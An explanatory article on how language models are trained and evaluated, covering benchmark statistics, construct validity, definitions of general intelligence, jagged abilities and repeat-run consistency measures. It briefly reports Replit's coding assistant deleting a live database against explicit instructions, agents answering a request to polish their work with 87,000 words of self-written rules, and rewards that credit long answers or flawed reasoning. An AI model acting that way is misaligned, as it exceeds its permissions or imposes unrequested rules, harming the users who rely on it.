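# Reliability of general competence in machine learning systems and how to evaluate it

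## How models are trained and what a test score measures

In machine learning, programs acquire their behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. The best-known product of machine learning is the large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The network is in effect one enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The same model can translate a letter, repair a program and work through a proof, so people tend to judge it by how well it does across many kinds of work. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, general-purpose models excel in complex settings but still fail at simple tasks such as counting objects. Understanding this uneven performance requires some knowledge of what training rewards and what a test score measures.

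### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining. The developer cuts a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that did. In symbols, the algorithm lowers the sum of −log p(next token | text so far) over the whole collection. This needs no human labelling, which let companies use almost anything they could scrape, as Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The objective rewards true or useful continuations only to the extent that they are also likely. A model fresh from pretraining may well answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

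Everything after that is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, people or a stronger model write examples of good answers, and the network trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, writes that this stage "teaches form", meaning that the model learns how to answer a request, lay out its working or call a tool in the right syntax. The objective measures how closely the model's output matches the example, token by token. A worked solution with one wrong digit in its last line matches the correct one very closely, so the objective penalizes the error very little.

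Reinforcement learning scores whole answers that the model has written itself and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. When the scores come from human ratings, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model using those predictions as scores. This method can be used for work that no program can check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses it for "open-ended quality, where no deterministic verifier exists". But the reward reflects what a judge likes on reading, and a reader can like an answer that is wrong, or like one because it is long. Rufus-Air adds a penalty for over-long answers to the reward model's score, presumably because the score alone did too little to discourage them.

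Verifiable rewards replace the judge with a program. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives the definition in one line:

r(p, y) = v(p, y) ∈ {0, 1}

Here p is the prompt, y the model's answer and v an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known result or a run of unit tests on a piece of code. Many developers train on this signal with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts one problem several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25, and each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Verma calls this the cold-start problem.

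Training at this stage ignores whatever the automatic check doesn't measure. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model's developers chose verifiable rewards because every prompt in their training set had an unambiguous automatic check. A prompt without such a check therefore can't be used in this stage. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out another limit: the reward shows that an attempt failed but not where, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning receives full reward. Some developers combine automatic checks with other methods. The third post-training stage of *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, mixes them with scores from a judging model, over roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

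There is some evidence that models have improved faster on tasks whose answers can be checked. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted trend lines to four measures of progress. Three of them, which draw heavily on mathematics and programming, began rising about two or three times as fast when reasoning models arrived. These models write out long working before they answer. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the change. Reinforcement learning and computing time per answer both increased in the same months, so the comparison cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. The results are still a reason not to assume that progress in mathematics means progress everywhere.

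### Benchmarks, agents and runs

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into a task and a metric that together stand for the phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the key exactly.

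Early language-model tests graded a single reply to a single question. Many current tests give the system a task, such as fixing a bug or rebooking a passenger. To do this, the model needs a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions, carries out the model's tool calls and decides when to stop. The model and harness together make an agent. One attempt at a task is a run, and two runs at the same task can end differently because a model normally picks its tokens partly at random. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each run. For grading, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome of a run from what the agent says about it. An agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

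An agent's score therefore measures the model and harness together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 per cent under a standard harness and 55.4 per cent under Anthropic's own. That difference is larger than the spread among the six leading models of the time, which scored within 4.9 points of one another under the standard harness. The effect can be smaller: Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that switching harness changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the range of chance, though the text processed per solved task varied up to 40-fold. Small tests make the effect harder to distinguish from chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound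 in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), the 2024 model GPT-4o solved four fewer of fifteen customer-service tasks after a change of harness, but noise alone made single runs differ by two tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used results from 22 agent benchmarks to estimate how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences, on a scale where 1 means that a fresh test would reproduce the ranking and 0 means that the ranking is noise. The figure was 0.935 to 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models regardless of harness. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the figure for models by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty comes from having tried too few harnesses. An agent leaderboard can therefore help people choose a product even when it is a poor guide to which model is better.

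### The promise behind a test score

A score on a few hundred cases is worth having because of a piece of elementary statistics. Let D be the distribution of cases met in use, meaning the mix of cases together with how often each kind turns up. Let f be the trained model, x a case, y its right answer, and ℓ(f(x), y) the loss, which for a pass-or-fail task is 0 for success and 1 for failure. The true error is the expected loss over D:

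R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D

Nobody can compute this, since nobody holds all the cases that D might deliver. A tester can compute the empirical error, the average loss on m test cases:

R̂(f) = (1/m) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₘ), yₘ) ]

Suppose the m cases are drawn independently from D and the developer fixed f before using the test set. Then, as *Train, Validation, and Test Sets* shows, each term has expected value R(f), so the average does too: E[R̂(f)] = R(f). The test error is correct on average, and it varies less from one test set to another as m grows. If a system succeeds on 80 per cent of cases, its score on a 100-case test will be within about eight points of that figure 95 times in 100.

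A test score can be relied on to estimate performance in use only when the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases met in use. *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence does not show which has the higher generalized accuracy. Neither figure measures accuracy on other kinds of questions.

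Test questions, or near copies of them, may end up in the training data, a problem called contamination. *Estimating the risk with a test sample* treats independence between test and training data as the guarantee behind a test score, and contamination removes that guarantee. Statistical theory calls for keeping the test set secret, but Hardt observes that in practice testers put it on the internet, which models now train on. In July 2026, NIST announced a testing programme that keeps its data out of developers' reach, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

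The test cases may also differ from those that arise in use, which is called distribution shift. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a high score does not predict performance on arithmetic with awkward numbers. General-purpose systems have a more basic problem than a badly chosen sample, because they have no settled D. For a spam filter, D is roughly next month's mail. For an assistant that people may ask for anything, the formula still holds, but nobody can write down D, and it changes as people find new uses for the assistant.

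Even a fair average doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed. A score of 80 per cent could come from an agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100, or from one that solves each of the 100 four times in five. A user can eventually learn to work around the first agent's failures, but can never fully trust the second. NIST found a milder case in two sets of questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one on reading small tables and one on spotting invalid logic. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on both, but their results varied more between questions on the table set and more between attempts at the same question on the logic set.

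Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that marked its model Claude Opus 4.5 as failing because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although the loophole served the customer better than the expected answer. In another benchmark, a task asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many runs, the most likely cause is a flaw in the task.

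### Construct validity

A test can be free of all these faults and still measure something other than what its name suggests. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists needed the idea because they can't observe personality directly to check a questionnaire against it, and nobody can directly observe "reasoning" in a language model either.

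In the fullest survey of whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to, Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark did so. Most papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were of concepts that are contested or lack a clear meaning. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0 per cent of the papers used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. The survey does not cover later benchmarks or tests that companies publish outside the conferences. Early in 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

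Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same declared subject rank models alike. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests, and its questions show why. In one, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right reply is that the text does not settle it, but a model might answer "John" out of prejudice or because it reads carelessly. Across the refusal, reasoning and comprehension tests, a shared score format (such as multiple choice or grading by another model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

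In the same data, tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning rank models in much the same order. The tests may fail to separate two abilities, or a single general ability may drive both, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not rule out the second possibility. The two explanations have very different implications for how general a model's competence is.

### Capability and reliability

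Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, under good conditions. Reliability is how dependably it does what it is capable of. Engineers who certify aircraft or reactors have long treated the two separately, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, carry their practice over to AI agents. They divide reliability into four parts:

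- consistency, whether repeated runs at the same task come out the same;
- robustness, whether performance holds when wording or conditions change;
- predictability, whether the system's stated confidence matches its results;
- severity, which they call safety, or how much damage a failure does.

Capability does not guarantee any of the four, and a less capable system can be thoroughly dependable within its range. An average success rate does not measure most of this, least of all severity, because it counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database against explicit instructions.

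A developer can raise a benchmark score by training a model to succeed occasionally at tasks it used to always fail, or to succeed every time at tasks it already completed often. The score alone does not show which happened. Neither change guarantees anything about the model's performance on kinds of work that appeared in neither the training nor the test. General competence means adequate performance over a wide and open-ended range of tasks, including kinds that training never covered. It remains a question whether training can produce competence that is both general and dependable, and how anyone could tell if it had.

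## General competence and uneven ability

People disagree about which tasks a generally competent system has to handle, how well it has to handle them, and whether strength at some tasks can make up for weakness at others. The best-known attempts to settle these questions are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The same systems can rank differently under different definitions.

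### Four definitions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for what was built into the system, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Skill alone doesn't count as intelligence because, as Krakauer summarises the argument in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a developer can produce skill with enough training data.

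Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solved examples of the 15-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9 per cent of the randomly scrambled boards in a test of 3,000. It would still score poorly on Chollet's measure, because a person can learn the puzzle from a handful of boards.

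A system trained on nearly everything that anyone will ask of it could be consistently useful and still score badly on this measure, because it needed so much experience to learn its skills. Chollet's definition is better suited to predicting how a system will cope with unforeseen work than to judging the work it already does. It is also hard to apply to commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect their training data. The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of the definition, try to get around this problem by using unfamiliar puzzles.

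In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, a framework that separates depth from breadth. Depth is how a system compares with people at a given task. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition of breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard. A general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" if it matches the 90th, and "Virtuoso" if it matches the 99th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a narrow Virtuoso, and notes that the framework placed the general systems of about 2024 no higher than "Emerging", the level below Competent.

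The framework has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five. The word "most" causes a bigger difficulty. A system that performs at the 90th percentile on 60 per cent of tasks and is useless at the rest would be an expert at most tasks. But a later paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), treats generality as a floor whose height determines the system's level. On that reading, the same system would rank near the bottom of the scale.

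In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
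|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Psychologists fixed the ten categories beforehand, so a developer can't pass by choosing a favourable subset. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the approach with this advantage, but points out that breadth here means coverage of the ten categories. The definition doesn't require a system to carry its abilities over to new conditions. The mathematics score also has a ceiling, because the questions stop at calculus. GPT-5 already had full marks, so a later model that proves research theorems would score no higher.

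General competence is harder to judge in systems that do tasks in ways humans don't. For example, developers make up for a model's missing long-term memory by feeding it very long texts or giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide a weakness. They expect the workarounds to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, though this may not matter to users whose tasks take an afternoon.

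*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives the most recent and most practical of the four definitions, under which an AI qualifies if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. The definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and therefore most whole jobs. Mollick judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. When asked to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton business school, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced it. Mollick stopped the experiment before finding out whether the model could run the business. The definition doesn't specify whether the task is to produce the plan or to run the company.

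None of the four definitions sets a required success rate, so a system that meets the standard one day and misses it the next could satisfy any of them, depending on when someone tested it. A 2022 definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", but gives no way to measure either.

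### How the choice of average decides what is general

Anyone who combines several ability scores into one number has to decide how much a strength can offset a weakness. If a system is scored from 0 to 100 on five abilities, the arithmetic mean is the sum of the scores divided by five, and the geometric mean is the fifth root of their product.

| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
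|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Uneven | 90, 80, 70, 59, 1 | 60 | 31 | 1 |

If 50 is the pass mark for general competence, both systems pass on the arithmetic mean, but only the even one passes on the geometric mean and the minimum. The systems' ranking can also change. Suppose the developer of the uneven system raises only its three best scores, to 100, 90 and 75. Its arithmetic mean rises to 65, ahead of the even system, while its geometric mean rises slightly to 33 and its minimum stays at 1.

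Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these as points on one scale, the generalized mean:

M_p = [ (s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n ]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the ability scores, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati applied it to the AI ability profiles from Hendrycks and colleagues, and GPT-5's score dropped from 58 per cent with the arithmetic mean (one percentage point above the published total) to 16 per cent with the geometric mean.

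The 16 per cent figure depends heavily on how Fourati handled a single score. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which would have made the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with one per cent would have raised the mean to about 39 per cent, and nobody can measure an ability finely enough to say which replacement is right.

The best average depends on the work. If a job needs all five abilities in turn, as running a business might, the weakest one limits the result and the minimum is the fairer summary. If users can choose which tasks to hand over, they can avoid those that rely on the weakest ability, and the arithmetic mean overstates the system's usefulness less than it seems to. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90 per cent with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

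### The jagged frontier

Researchers call a system "jagged" when it does some hard things very well and fails at others that look no harder. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it.

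On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced results that graders rated over 40 per cent better. Another task asked which of a company's brands deserved investment, and the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with details in interview notes. Consultants without GPT-4 got this right about 84 per cent of the time, and those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The researchers had picked this task because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the result doesn't show how often such tasks come up in ordinary work. It does show that skilled professionals could miss the model's mistakes even in their own field.

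Morris and colleagues propose a measure of jaggedness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which makes the differences comparable across tasks. They cap extreme values, for example at 3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks, so a model that is above people by the same amount on every task, or below them by the same amount on every task, scores 0.

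In one worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 units above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, for an index of 0.91. The later model looks more even, but two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, and the human averages came from different groups, with competition entrants for the mathematics and ordinary adults for the puzzles.

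Mollick's use of the word has changed. In a passage from April 2025 that Willison (2025) reproduces, Mollick described the models of the day as superhuman in some areas but so unreliable that it often took human expertise to work out where they could be used. By November 2026 Mollick was writing that the unevenness now consisted of lapses of taste and judgement and "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

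In one test, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model built a website covering 35 works, and Mollick checked it and found no major factual errors. But the first version was a tedious fifteen-week course, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but didn't notice any of them on its own.

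The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) reports in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* that, in another of the tests, a team of agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. When told to stop and polish what they had, the agents set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

These are one experienced user's impressions of one model, mostly from single attempts at tasks the user chose. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found them convincing but could not afford to repeat the tasks. The impressions can't establish that simple errors have disappeared, and the International AI Safety Report still listed miscounting objects among such errors earlier that year.

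### The general factor in benchmark scores

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others, which suggests that a model's abilities are related. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as closely (0.68) as pairs from the same category (0.79).

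In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in language models using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. One such sum accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with usually 40 to 60 per cent in people.

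Some of that 90 per cent arises because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. After Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77 per cent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half on a larger and more varied set of tests.

Epoch AI turns this regularity into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Its *Methodology* uses a formula from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers:

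expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 25 to 72 per cent. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the same move raises it only from 39 to 59 per cent. Epoch AI fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

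A high index value is good evidence that a model will do well on another benchmark of the kinds the index includes. It is weaker evidence about any one field, since a model with a general score of 155 can score 160 in mathematics. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to popular benchmarks. The index also fails to predict some results on CoworkerBench, a test of open-ended work.

The index does not show why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it improves the model everywhere. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a better model should also be better at work that nobody trained or tested it for if the deep world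 is the real one, while there is no particular reason to expect this in the contingent world.

Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world because of a second, much weaker pattern in the scores, which was only borderline significant. Anthropic's Claude models did unusually well at agent tasks and relatively poorly at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits where Anthropic had put its effort. Krakauer reports further signs of specialisation, including an average correlation of −0.24 between benchmarks after the general factor is removed. That figure is little evidence of specialisation, because the factor weights the five tests almost equally, so what is left of each model's scores must sum to roughly zero, and this alone forces an average of about −0.25.

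Models can have jagged abilities even when the general factor is very strong, because the factor describes how models differ from one another and jaggedness describes how a model differs from people. If every model fails a task that people find easy, the task shows jaggedness but adds nothing to the factor, because the models' scores on it don't differ.

### People are uneven too

A natural objection is that people are uneven too. A fine surgeon may be hopeless with a spreadsheet, and we don't usually conclude that the surgeon lacks general intelligence. Morris and colleagues accept this point, so their measure compares models with groups of people and counts a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human ones. The remaining complaint is that the pattern of a model's weaknesses is unfamiliar, whereas colleagues can plan around a person's weaknesses because they know roughly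 where to expect them.

Bhatia's puzzle model illustrates this reply. Anyone who watched a person solve thousands of scrambled boards would trust that person with a board one move from finished. The model failed on such a board, and also on one that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent. The way Bhatia made the training set helps explain the failure. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set contained hardly any easy ones. This was a tiny model with a single skill, and it doesn't follow that a large one has the same gap. But it shows that a model can fail on the tasks a human observer would be least likely to check.

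The reply has limits because unfamiliar weaknesses can become familiar. Bhatia could explain the puzzle model's failure from its training data, and regular users learn what their tools are bad at. But users' knowledge goes out of date with each new model, and they seldom have access to the training data. An organisation can also make up for one employee's weaknesses by hiring another with different ones, whereas a thousand copies of one model share the same weaknesses.

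If Mollick is right about the newest models, their failures are also becoming more like people's. Managers are used to staff who hand in dull first drafts or answer a vague instruction with a rulebook, and they deal with this by reviewing work early and saying when to stop. Such review takes time from someone with enough taste to see the problem.

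## Consistency across repeated attempts

Someone who delegates a task to an assistant and never checks the result needs to know how often the assistant would succeed if it repeated the task. A manager who reviews every draft can tolerate more variation. Testers measure consistency by running each task several times, but the same runs can produce a very high or very low score depending on how the testers count successes.

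### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose a model succeeds at a given task with probability p on every run, and its runs are independent of one another. Three measures are in common use:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, which is p;
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k;
- pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed, which is p^k.

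A benchmark score is the average of one of these measures over all the tasks. The three are equal when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises, so pass@k tracks capability and pass^k tracks consistency.

Nobody knows p, so testers have to estimate these quantities from n runs of which c succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula is the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the second is 1 minus the share that contain only failures. If a model succeeds on 7 of 10 runs and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. Of these, 35 contain only successes and one contains only failures, so pass^3 is 29 per cent and pass@3 is 99 per cent.

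Cubing 0.7 is a simpler way to estimate pass^3 and gives 34 per cent, but this method overestimates on average because a lucky result raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased because any particular choice of k runs has probability p^k of containing only successes.

### Two systems with the same average

Two systems can both score 90 per cent on pass@1 if System A solves each task with probability 0.9 on any attempt, while System B always solves the same 90 per cent of tasks and never solves the rest.

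| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

A and B are equally reliable on a single unchecked attempt at a randomly chosen task, since each fails one time in ten. A is better when the user has a dependable way to check results. A mathematician with a proof-checking program can run A until a proof passes, which takes 1.1 runs on average, but B will never prove a tenth of the theorems, however many times it is run. Taking a majority vote over several runs also helps only A.

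B is better for recurring work that nobody checks. A payroll office with the same 100 jobs every month can find the ten that B gets wrong and do them by hand from then on. With A, a different ten or so will usually fail each month, so someone has to inspect all 100.

B's errors, however, are harder to notice. Running A twice and comparing the answers will expose many of its mistakes, but B may give the same wrong answer both times. If the tasks are customer requests, B also fails the same customers every time.

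Real systems fall between A and B. A system with a pass@1 of m must have a pass^k between m^k, which is A's position, and m, which is B's. The upper limit holds because p^k is never more than p. For the lower limit, the average of p^k over tasks is never below the k-th power of the average p (Jensen's inequality). When k = 2, the difference between the two is the variance of p across tasks, which can't be negative. For larger k, the curve p^k bends upwards, so spreading out the values of p raises the average of p^k. A score near the bottom of the range means that failures are scattered over all the tasks, and a score near the top means that a few tasks account for most of them.

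### Why the same request gives different results

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software draws each token at random with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the model's score for that token and T is a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely, and at zero the software always chooses it, which is called greedy decoding.

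Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but on commercial services it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits. With three digits, adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

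The order of additions changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. An identical batch would give identical output to the last digit, but users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them. Thinking Machines sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers, which all shared the same first 102 tokens. With software that kept the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

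Most rounding differences have no effect because the highest-scoring token usually stays the highest, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. The exceptions occur when the top tokens have nearly equal scores. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one run. On another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent.

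Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Across these set-ups, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. Its accuracy on a set of 500 problems varied by only 1 point. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all of the variation, though it takes more memory and computing time.

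Removing this randomness makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't make the model more competent. If a model would get a question right 90 per cent of the time with it, greedy decoding on a perfectly repeatable server will give the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. A user who rephrases the question slightly may get the other answer. Measuring pass^k by sending an identical prompt to such a server will therefore show perfect consistency on every question the model gets right, but won't show how close the model came to getting them wrong.

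Small differences grow in long runs because the model bases each new token on everything it has already written. It may start a problem with algebra on one run and with geometry on the next. Agents can diverge even more because their early actions change the situation they work in. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but in varying order.

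Sometimes the outcome depends on the sequence of an agent's actions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated shop that allows only one exchange per order, so an agent has to list all the items before it acts. When a customer asked to exchange "a couple of items", GPT-4o exchanged the first one straight away and could no longer exchange the second.

### τ-bench and the origin of pass^k

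Programmers were already using pass@k to test models that write code, where unit tests can pick out the one good attempt among many. Yao and colleagues, at the software company Sierra, introduced pass^k because a customer service agent gets only one chance with each customer. Their benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer with instructions the agent can't see, and the agent must help by talking to the customer, looking things up and changing a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer everything the task requires.

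GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested, with a pass@1 of 61.2 per cent on the shop tasks and 35.2 per cent on the airline tasks. Its pass^8, the chance of solving a task in all eight attempts, was below 25 per cent on the shop tasks. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent (0.612 to the eighth power). The real figure is far higher, so GPT-4o's failures must have been concentrated on some tasks. But GPT-4o can't have been fully dependable on more than a quarter of the shop tasks, because every task that an agent always solves counts in full towards pass^8.

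The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so much of the variation probably came from the customer's wording. In this benchmark, pass^8 therefore measures a mixture of consistency and robustness to wording. That is reasonable for customer service, where customers phrase the same request differently, but it doesn't measure how much the agent would vary if the customer's words stayed the same.

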